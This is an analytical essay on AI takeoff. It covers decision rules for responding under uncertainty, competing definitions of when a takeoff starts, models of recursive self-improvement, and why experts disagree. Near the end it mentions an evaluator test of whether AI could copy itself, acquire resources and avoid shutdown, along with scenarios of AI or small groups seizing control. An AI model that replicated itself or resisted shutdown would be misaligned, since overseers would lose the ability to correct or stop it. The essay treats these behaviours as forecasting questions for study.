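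Safety research may take even longer. Gan calculates that bringing the final system's danger down to the ceiling would take at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power. He bases this on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. He allows that later research may achieve more, which was also Bostrom's reason for preferring a late pause. But a pause that begins after the danger has passed the ceiling doesn't prevent the months of excess danger before it.

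Actors can often prepare a response without carrying it out. In the earlier example with h at 20%, acting now gains an average of 5.0 and waiting gains 4.85. If training inspectors and testing shutdown procedures in advance cut h to 5%, waiting would gain about 6.9. Preparing and waiting would then beat acting now as long as the preparation costs less than about 1.9, compared with 10 for the full response. An actor who isn't yet ready to order a halt may therefore still have good reason to prepare so that it can order one quickly.

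### When nobody trusts the probabilities

The waiting rule requires a value for p, and some people think no estimate of p can be trusted. Decision theorists have proposed rules that seem not to require one. Under maximin, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, you first work out each option's regret in each possible state of the world, which is how much worse it is than the best option for that state. You then choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

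The next table applies both rules to the running example and adds the average loss at p = 15% for comparison. The losses from waiting are averages with s = 30%.

| Option | Loss if a takeoff follows | Loss if none follows | Worst loss | Largest regret | Average loss at p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait, with h at 10% | 19 | 7 | 19 | 9 | 8.8 |
| Wait, with h at 20% | 28 | 7 | 28 | 18 | 10.2 |
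| Never act | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 | 15 |

Maximin favours acting now in every case. Minimax regret, like average loss, favours waiting if h is 10% and acting if h is 20%. Both maximin and minimax regret rule out never acting.

Both rules depend on probabilities more than they seem to. The rows for waiting use s and h, which are probabilities. If the only options are to act now or never, maximin gives the same answer here as being certain of a takeoff, because each option's worst loss is in the takeoff column. Minimax regret then gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance of a takeoff, because both depend only on whether b is larger than c. Suppose a response causes a loss of 10 and prevents only 11 of the 100 units of harm. Maximin would recommend it however unlikely a takeoff was, while expected value would require a probability of at least 91%.

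Strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for action against a serious danger even without proof that it is real, have the same weakness. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry dangers too, so a regulator who took the principle literally would have to forbid both acting and not acting. He argues that the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. His objection is strongest against drastic responses. If a worldwide halt could lead to a lasting dictatorship, and someone counts that as a loss of 100, then acting and not acting have the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. The objection is much weaker against reporting rules or trained inspectors, which have no comparable worst case.

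The opposite mistake is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody can predict how they will go. The blogger Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. In the example, never acting beats acting now only if p is below 10%, so anyone who defends inaction because p is unknowable is behaving as though they knew it was small. Alexander's point doesn't show that p is large. A sceptic may have good arguments that it is small, but those arguments have to be about AI and can't rest on uncertainty alone.

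Regulators are also unsure what companies know. Koh and Sanguanmoo study how to regulate a better-informed company that gains more than society does if a technology turns out well, or loses less if it turns out badly. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows, by capping how far the company can scale the technology in each period and revising the cap as the regulator learns. Each period's cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. If the company goes slower than the cap allows, it has a reason to be careful, and society has at least as much reason to be.

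A speed limit also allows some learning by doing, which a full pause would stop. But the regulator in this model starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the result doesn't help someone who doesn't have one. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where to set the limits and how to enforce them.

### What can people leave to later AI?

Another reason to put off preparation is that AI may soon do it better. A sceptic might argue that if superintelligence turns out misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can handle everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. For example, there is little point in spending more on searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology that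 reshapes people's preferences, because they expect both to arrive late in a takeoff, though they would still like a few people to build expertise.

Other problems may arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a company or a country. A more capable system would not help restore the balance of power later, because the group would control it. AI could also disrupt public debate before anyone has AI that can help manage the disruption.

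Some opportunities also close early. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed this up much. Officials need time to learn about AI before they have to make decisions about it. Political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last years, so whoever holds power when a takeoff begins may well hold it throughout. In some fields, governments are already setting rules that could last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years.

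Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having all of them. Once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Waiting for better evidence would lose the bargain, because the evidence that shows which country needs to be restrained also removes that country's reason to agree. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would be very hard to make such a promise credible, and a country that already expects to win has less reason to sign.

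People can also prepare to use later AI well. Procurement and confidentiality rules often prevent government staff who work on sensitive matters from using the best available models. Changing those rules could take a long time, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think getting AI's help even a few months sooner could be enormously useful during a takeoff. They also suggest postponing some decisions. For example, countries could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to consult better AI about how to govern space. Such an agreement makes waiting safer because it keeps the choice open.

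MacAskill and Moorhouse don't estimate how much this preparation would achieve, so their argument is more useful for identifying which tasks can't wait than for deciding how much to spend on them. The argument also applies to bargaining power. AI companies currently depend on machine-learning researchers, who could refuse as a group to work for any company that crosses agreed red lines. They would lose most of that influence once AI could do their jobs.

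## What would count as the start of a takeoff?

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Automating AI Research* that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening." Four months later, Chan and colleagues, including Clark, judged that AI had not yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion. The two views are compatible. By "takeoff" Clark meant the approach to full automation, which he did not expect in 2026 but thought at least 60% likely by the end of 2028. The later paper was about an explosion that such automation might cause. People who use "takeoff" in these different senses can disagree about whether one has begun even if they agree on all the facts.

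### From helping to exploding

On the weakest definition, a takeoff starts when AI contributes to its own development. Fortune (2025) explained the term in roughly this way, as the moment AI begins to self-improve. But researchers used AI to find better training algorithms in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives both examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He applies "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback loop of this kind, even one in which people do almost all the work and the gains soon fizzle out. By this definition, takeoff started years ago, and knowing that gives little help in predicting what comes next.

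A stronger definition requires AI to speed up progress measurably. Using it means estimating how fast progress would have been without AI and deciding how large and lasting the speed-up must be. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, mostly because of AI. That would meet a low threshold but might not meet one of a sustained doubling, which Anthropic said in August it had not reached.

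The answer can also depend on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the odds that the best program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so observers can disagree about whether the same history shows steady or accelerating progress.

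Chan and colleagues quote a definition by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, under which acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is sufficient to speed up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. A company whose progress doubles after it has also hired staff and bought chips has therefore not shown that its AI could keep the acceleration going alone. A clean test would be to freeze staff and compute and see whether progress still accelerated, but no frontier company has a commercial reason to try this.

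Self-sustaining acceleration could still be mild. An intelligence explosion also requires a large speed-up, so that years of progress fit into months or less. Two years of progress in six months would be a fourfold speed-up, and five years in six months would be tenfold. Chan and colleagues want companies to report data that would help governments detect the "onset" of an explosion, but they don't choose a multiple. They acknowledge in a note that defining an explosion precisely is "tricky" and leave it to future work.

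In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic measure of takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, as he defined it, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double, and doubling it in four years would require about 19% a year. Christiano meant to classify a takeoff's speed, not to date its start, but some people might treat the first four-year doubling as the start. That doubling would probably come late. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that after an explosion inside the laboratories, companies would still have to redesign their work and governments would still have to build expertise.

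### Growth towards a vertical asymptote

The most demanding definition is mathematical. Let A be an AI system's capability. Many models assume that A grows at the rate

dA/dt = k × A^q

where k is a positive constant and q measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. If q is 1, growth is exponential, which means the same percentage gain every month. If q is above 1, the percentage itself rises, and the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, a date before which A passes every finite level. For example, if q is 2 and both A and k start at 1, with time in years, capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine and 10 after just under eleven. At twelve months it has no finite value.

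The accelerating case that Chan and colleagues work through also has such a date. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and even infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say that real constraints make this impossible, and Ord treats the date as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then.

Ord's main argument is that these equations leave out the time it takes to go round the loop. A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help build the next one. He calls the length of one trip round the loop the generation time. If A_n is capability after n trips, then

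A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where f(A) is the improvement that a system of capability A can make. Suppose each trip takes three months and f(A) is A squared. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 6, then 42, and reaches 1,806 by the end of the year. That is extraordinarily fast, but it can't become infinite, because a year contains only four trips and each adds a finite amount. The same is true for any other f. It is also true if the generation time shrinks but can never fall below some minimum, even a minimum of one minute.

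An asymptote therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff sketched such a case in 1985. If computers did the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and all of them together would take four years. The trips must shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote. When the total is finite, adding just one unit of capability on each trip is enough to produce an asymptote.

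Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to make chips can take decades, and improving a model's main training run takes months. An AI agent might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but that changes only a small part of what makes it a good researcher, and the gains would probably run out soon.

He suggests a more plausible path. Progress begins as an exponential at human speed, accelerates while automation shortens the loop, settles into a much faster exponential when the loop can't get any shorter, and eventually levels off. This path has no asymptote, but it could still be dangerous. If automation made progress ten times as fast and then progress stopped accelerating, a decade's worth would still happen every year.

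### What the public claims mean

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the same post, he describes people using AI tools to build better AI as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguishes from a system updating its own code autonomously. So he seems to rely on the weakest definition, that AI contributes to its own development. He also calls progress "one smooth curve", but a smooth exponential has no date that stands out as the start.

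By July 2026 he had gone further, saying on the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). About six weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that people still decided which ideas to pursue and whether to scale up a system. On the same day, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that he expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, implying that it was still to come.

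Elon Musk's claims are harder to match to a definition. In January 2026 he said on Peter Diamandis's *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", citing AI's exponential growth (LaPresse, 2026). But in exponential growth q is 1, and the growth rate doesn't rise. On 31 January, after AI agents had begun posting on their own social network, he wrote on X that these were "just the very early stages" (Fortune, 2026). In July he again said, "We are in the Singularity". Electrek (2026) reports that he had predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026. That record makes his word weak evidence, though the claim could still be true.

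The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of these executives has defined "singularity", and then tries several definitions. One is technology growing beyond human control, to which he replies that people can still switch the systems off. Another is I. J. Good's machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Marcus calls the claim that we have reached this point "laughable", since by his count AI could do at most two of ten things that such a machine ought to manage. An article from the University of Sydney uses the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 definition, in which machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves too quickly for anyone to predict or control, and concludes that today's systems do neither.

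These are good replies to the claim that the singularity has arrived in Good's or Vinge's sense. But they don't show that AI has failed to speed up research, and Altman accepts in his post that the loop is not autonomous.

Some of the disagreement is about what will happen, and would remain even if everyone used the same terms. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research group GovAI, argues that AI would need so much real-world data to master research that a takeoff could take several years longer. Tom Davidson of Forethought, another research group, expects AI to learn mostly in digital environments and to need only a little real-world data.

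### Which definitions has AI met?

| A takeoff starts when | Status in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes to its own development | Met years ago | AI was already improving training algorithms in 2016 |
| AI measurably speeds progress | Probably met at Anthropic | METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, though some analyses give only 1.1 |
| Progress accelerates without more people or compute | Undecidable, but probably unmet | Chan and colleagues thought the gains were still too small in September, and companies keep adding compute |
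| Years of progress fit into months | Unmet | At 1.9 times the old pace, two years of progress still take more than one year |
| Machines exceed human intelligence and improve themselves | Unmet | People still set research priorities and decide which systems to scale up |
| World output doubles in four years | Unmet | Growth is far below 19% a year |
| Growth heads for a vertical asymptote | Undecidable | No finite set of measurements can show it |

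### Why waiting for the start doesn't work

Most of the stronger definitions can only be confirmed some time after the event. METR published its estimate about a year after the speed-up began. Christiano's first marker takes four years to complete. Anyone checking whether years of progress now fit into months has to collect months of data and estimate what would have happened without AI.

Even in hindsight, it may not be possible to tell whether growth is heading toward an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop, and returns could still strengthen or fade. Ord imagines monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, which looks explosive but would have no asymptote if the pattern continued. He still counts rising returns as some evidence for an explosion.

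A measure can also go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system's reliability on a fixed set of tasks reaches 100%, its average time between failures becomes infinite. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves similarly. An infinite time horizon would show that a model had mastered the kinds of task METR uses, but the model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

A government that promised to act at "the start of a takeoff" would therefore be years late under the weakest definition and might never act under the strongest. The definitions in between can leave very little time to respond. In Chan and colleagues' accelerating case, progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 17 months. Their equations imply that it reaches twice the starting pace after about 9.5 months and four times after about 14. If the government defines the start as a fourfold pace and needs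 three months of data to confirm it, confirmation will come at about the time progress reaches the tenfold pace. If it used a twofold pace instead, it would have between four and five months left after confirmation before progress became tenfold. A real takeoff could be slower, since this case assumes full automation from the outset and no shortage of compute or data.

An actor can respond to a probability without waiting for confirmation, but it has to be the probability of the event that would cause the harm. Someone might be 90% sure that AI is speeding up research but only 15% sure that years of progress will soon fit into months. If the harm of 100 in the running example comes from progress that outruns society's ability to respond, p is 15%. Using 90% would make almost any response look worthwhile. A sceptic who used the probability of a vertical asymptote, which may be close to zero,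 could dismiss almost every response.

Governments could also monitor the feedback loop directly. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and later reinforcement learning. On the path he finds plausible, shorter generation times cause the acceleration, so governments might see these times falling steadily before the effect on capability is large enough to measure.

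## Why does the same evidence leave informed observers apart?

People who agree on what a takeoff is can still disagree about whether one is coming. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research. For a day and a half, it hosted people from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They included Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a year, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts much slower change.

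*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier.

### Four models of automation

Participants often talked past each other because they had different models of automation in mind. Toner and colleagues describe four:

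- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the research. It might raise productivity by 20% at first, then tenfold, then a thousandfold, because each speed-up helps to remove the next bottleneck.
- Fizzle: AI takes over more and more of the work, but the research yields too little to keep the loop going, and capabilities level off early.
- Amdahl's law: AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as devising whole research programmes. The work that people still do sets the pace.
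- Expanding pie: Whenever AI takes over a task, further progress turns out to need some new contribution that only people can make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

All four models predict that AI will write more and more of the code. Toner and colleagues conclude that the dispute will be hard to settle in advance, because both camps hold assumptions that let them treat contrary evidence as temporary. At the time of the workshop, for instance, the best AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect slow progress can reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so AI is only reaching the next obstacle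 sooner.

A later experiment can also be read either way. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both cases. Sceptics can point to the rejections, while optimists can argue that engineering is no longer the obstacle. Two cases are too few to show which matters more.

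### How one sign leads to two conclusions

Suppose two people each put the chance of a takeoff in the next few years at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. They then learn that AI writes most of the code at a frontier company. Both think this would be 90% likely if a takeoff were coming. The first thinks it would be 80% likely even without one, because code is easy to check and therefore easy to automate. Her likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. The second thinks it would be only 30% likely without a takeoff, so his ratio is 90/30, or 3.

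| | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.28 | 22% |
| Second person | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |

Neither has made an arithmetic mistake, and more evidence of the same kind would widen the gap between their estimates. After three independent signs with these ratios, the first would be at 26% and the second at 87%. They would converge only if they saw evidence that both considered strong. If both gave the next sign a ratio of 20, their estimates would rise from 22% and 43% to 85% and 94%.

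The gap matters only for some decisions. Both people would support a reporting rule with an action threshold of 1%, and would have done so before they learned anything about the code. If a response has a threshold of 25%, only the second person would act. Workshop participants similarly disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparations should begin.

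### Are the returns to research high enough?

How strongly you take heavy use of AI for coding as evidence of a takeoff depends on whether you think progress would accelerate once AI did all the research. That acceleration requires r, the returns to research effort, to be above 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It compares growth in each field's software efficiency with growth in its number of papers, a stand-in for research effort, and its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues based their accelerating case on these estimates. In that case, after about a year and a half, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, provided r stays at this level and no other bottleneck appears.

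The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, Ho and Whitfill consider r 90% likely to be between about 1.1 and 3.2. Their ranges for the other two fields start at about 0.4 and 0.7, values at which progress would fade.

The data could also bias estimates of r in either direction. Papers on language models leave out work in other fields that the models draw on, such as a computer vision technique that many of them use. Ho and Whitfill think that counting more outside research would probably raise r, because research effort has grown more slowly in academia than in companies. But Chan and colleagues point out that software improved while companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software may have come from the extra compute. Correcting for that would lower r.

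Ho and Whitfill also tried a second method, using OpenAI's growth since late 2022. They put annual growth (continuously compounded) at about 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for spending on compute and 0.85 for staff. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, dividing the growth in output by the growth in inputs gives

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

All of these estimates come from a period when the numbers of researchers and chips were both increasing. In a loop that runs on software alone, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips doesn't. Ho and Whitfill consider a simple model in which the fixed supply of chips reduces r in proportion to compute's share of spending. With that share at two-thirds, r falls from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so under this assumption the same data imply a fizzle instead of an explosion.

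### Can more researchers make up for a lack of chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One implied that extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The other, in which useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, implied that it can't. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others, calls these findings inconclusive.

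Better software might ease the compute shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this could let progress keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. But Chan and colleagues note that in Whitfill and Wu's analysis, better software isn't enough by itself, because it also makes the largest training runs more efficient, and experiments have to keep up with those runs.

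Even if compute is a bottleneck, it may not bind soon enough to prevent an explosion. Suppose the pace of software progress is

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute, L is research labour and both start at 1. A negative ρ means that neither can fully replace the other. If compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, the pace approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up | Time for a year's worth of progress |
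|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times | 11 days |
| −0.5 | 4 times | 3 months |
| −1 | 2 times | 6 months |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30, close to the first row, and quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ. A ceiling of 32 would still allow years of progress in months, but a ceiling of 2 would not. Two people could therefore agree that compute will be a bottleneck and still disagree about whether to expect an intelligence explosion.

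### How strong is the loop now?

r describes a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also try to measure the loop as it is today. They multiply three numbers:

1. r, the return to research effort.
2. How much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve.

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of the three numbers is above 1. They set the first, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the third number about 6.5. The second must then be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9%, based on the productivity gains AI engineers have reported since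 coding agents appeared. The product is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the loop can't yet sustain itself.

The result depends heavily on r. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the product would be about 1.1 and the acceleration would already be self-sustaining. If r were 1.2, the product would be only 0.7. The true r could also be below 1. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may now be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. They don't adjust for this because nobody outside the companies knows how much of research spending goes to running AI. They call their calculation very rough and see evidence that the 9% has been rising.

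Sceptics think the gap is much larger. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it has to be only about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength doubled every year, it would close the smaller gap in about nine months and the larger one in roughly two to three years, so the two sides would disagree by only a couple of years. But nobody has shown that the loop will keep getting stronger, and a sceptic could reasonably expect it to stall.

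A self-sustaining acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute to zero, training becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model.

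Faster AI research would also not necessarily lead to equally fast progress in other fields. Some of the CSET participants found it self-evident that AI able to automate AI research would be good at most other things too. Others thought it would still need costly data and a lot of trial and error in each new field. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* is closer to the second group. It predicts that AI will become reliable at many tasks it now usually fails, but that software will remain subject to largely the same constraints. One reader replied on Interconnects that once AI can do all research engineering, people working without its help would need perhaps five years to automate the rest of AI research. That reader is mainly unsure how soon AI will master the engineering, while a sceptic is more likely to doubt the five-year estimate.

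### Professional background and private data

People's views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

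Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. However, 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

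To explain this divide, the academics interviewed described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that a researcher who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People at the companies said that their leaders encourage such discussions and that they had seen earlier objections to fast progress turn out to be wrong. But people who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join those companies, and companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

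None of this shows which side is right, but it affects how much each side's opinions should count as evidence. If an employee of an AI company would predict rapid progress whether or not it was coming, the prediction has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is little evidence either way. The same is true of scepticism from an academic who would be sceptical in any case. A company researcher who starts to doubt the loop, or an academic who starts to worry about it, provides stronger evidence.

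The interviews can't show how common each view is, because Field and colleagues didn't choose people at random. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. They also used Anthropic's Claude to classify people's positions for their charts. The interviews took place before most of the evidence from 2026 existed, so some participants may have changed their minds.

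Company researchers also see data that academics don't. Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, which is patchy and may be selective. Outsiders could see even less if companies stop releasing their best research models. The interview study's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to keep such models increasingly to themselves, but its main text reports that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this.

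### When should disagreement persist?

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people start with the same prior probabilities, update them correctly and have common knowledge of each other's current estimates, those estimates must be equal, even if the two have seen different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Each person has to take the other's estimate into account because it contains information about the evidence behind it.

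The theorem suggests that an academic and a well-informed company researcher should each move some way towards the other's view. But they would agree completely only if they had the same priors about everything relevant. The two people in the coding example both started at 20%, but they already disagreed about how likely heavy AI coding would be without a takeoff, so they didn't have a common prior in Aumann's sense.

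The psychology paper *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that the same evidence can even push two rational people in opposite directions if they disagree about a background fact. Suppose AI's share of research work at a company doubles, but the company's models improve no faster than before. This could mean that automation doesn't help much, or that its benefits take a long time to appear. The next table gives made-up probabilities of seeing this evidence in each case.

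| | If benefits take a long time to appear | If benefits appear at once |
|---|---|---|
| A takeoff is coming | 60% | 10% |
| No takeoff is coming | 40% | 40% |

Two people accept this table, and both start with a 20% chance of a takeoff. One is 90% sure that the benefits take a long time. For her, the evidence has a probability of 55% if a takeoff is coming (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%) and 40% if not, so her estimate rises to about 26%. The other puts the chance of a long delay at 10%. For him, the evidence has a probability of 15% if a takeoff is coming and 40% if not, so his estimate falls to about 9%. At an action threshold of 10%, only she would now act.

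Informed observers can reasonably go on disagreeing until they learn how long the benefits take to appear. Making up a new excuse after every surprise is less reasonable. If the rival view made each surprising result twice as likely, explaining away one or two might be fair, but five independent results would shift the odds in its favor by a factor of 32. Observers can guard against making such excuses by writing down in advance how likely they think each result is under both views.

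Talking to opponents may not close the gap either. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 experts and skilled forecasters who disagreed worked together to find out why. The concerned group gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

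They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. The project was about catastrophe rather than takeoff, and its participants may have expected the decisive events to come after 2030. Its results still suggest that a single finding is unlikely to make the camps agree.

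### Observations that could separate the camps

The most useful observations would test the assumptions the camps disagree about. The suggestions in this table come mainly from Ho and Whitfill and from Toner and colleagues.

| Question | What to observe | Favours faster progress | Favours slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is compute a bottleneck? | Give research teams different compute budgets at random | Teams with little compute still find many improvements | Their output falls roughly in line with their budgets |
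| Do cheap experiments work? | Test the same improvements on small and large models | Small tests predict what works at scale | Many improvements fail at scale |
| Where do software gains come from? | Separate the effects of better data and better algorithms | Mostly from algorithms | Mostly from data |
| Will people remain necessary? | Track what human researchers do as AI improves | Their work disappears | They keep finding new work that AI can't do |
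| Do research skills transfer? | Measure how much data AI needs to learn tasks in new fields | Less and less | As much as before |

Only a few companies could run the most informative of these experiments, because testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a frontier training run. As a cheap substitute for the first experiment, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be opinions, but from the people who make these trade-offs.

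Observers should also choose milestones that both camps consider difficult. When Field and colleagues asked interviewees what would change their view, the milestone mentioned most often was coding ability. A year later, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but the dispute continued. One doctoral student proposed a harder test, in which AI devises a new approach to post-training (improving a model after its main training run) and shows that it works on a 30-billion-parameter model. Passing this test would be better evidence that AI can originate research as well as carry it out.

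Some of the best evidence may arrive late. Toner and colleagues rank AI research tasks in levels, from engineering up through running experiments and coming up with ideas to setting a research strategy. They warn that there may be little sign of progress on the hardest tasks until shortly before full automation. At the time of writing, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. As a partial solution, they suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each level to the next.

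## Do people misjudge compounding growth and unfamiliar danger?

Two well-known biases could delay a response to a takeoff, although observers can also disagree about one without anyone making a mistake. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by compounding. Psychologists have measured it many times, though almost never in AI experts. Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of an unfamiliar danger as ordinary events. The evidence for it comes from floods, fires and evacuations, and is harder to interpret.

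### Guessing where a curve goes

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people five yearly values of an index, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to guess its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

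A simple formula describes these guesses. Suppose a quantity grows as

y = e^(g × x)

where x is the number of years and g is the growth rate. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), people continue the series as though it were

y = (α × e^(β × g))^x

Here β is the share of the growth rate that people take into account, and α reflects how willing they are to give large numbers. If both are 1, the guess is correct. For most people in the 1975 experiment, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. With β at 0.20 and α at 1, someone who sees the series above multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.72 and guesses about 400.

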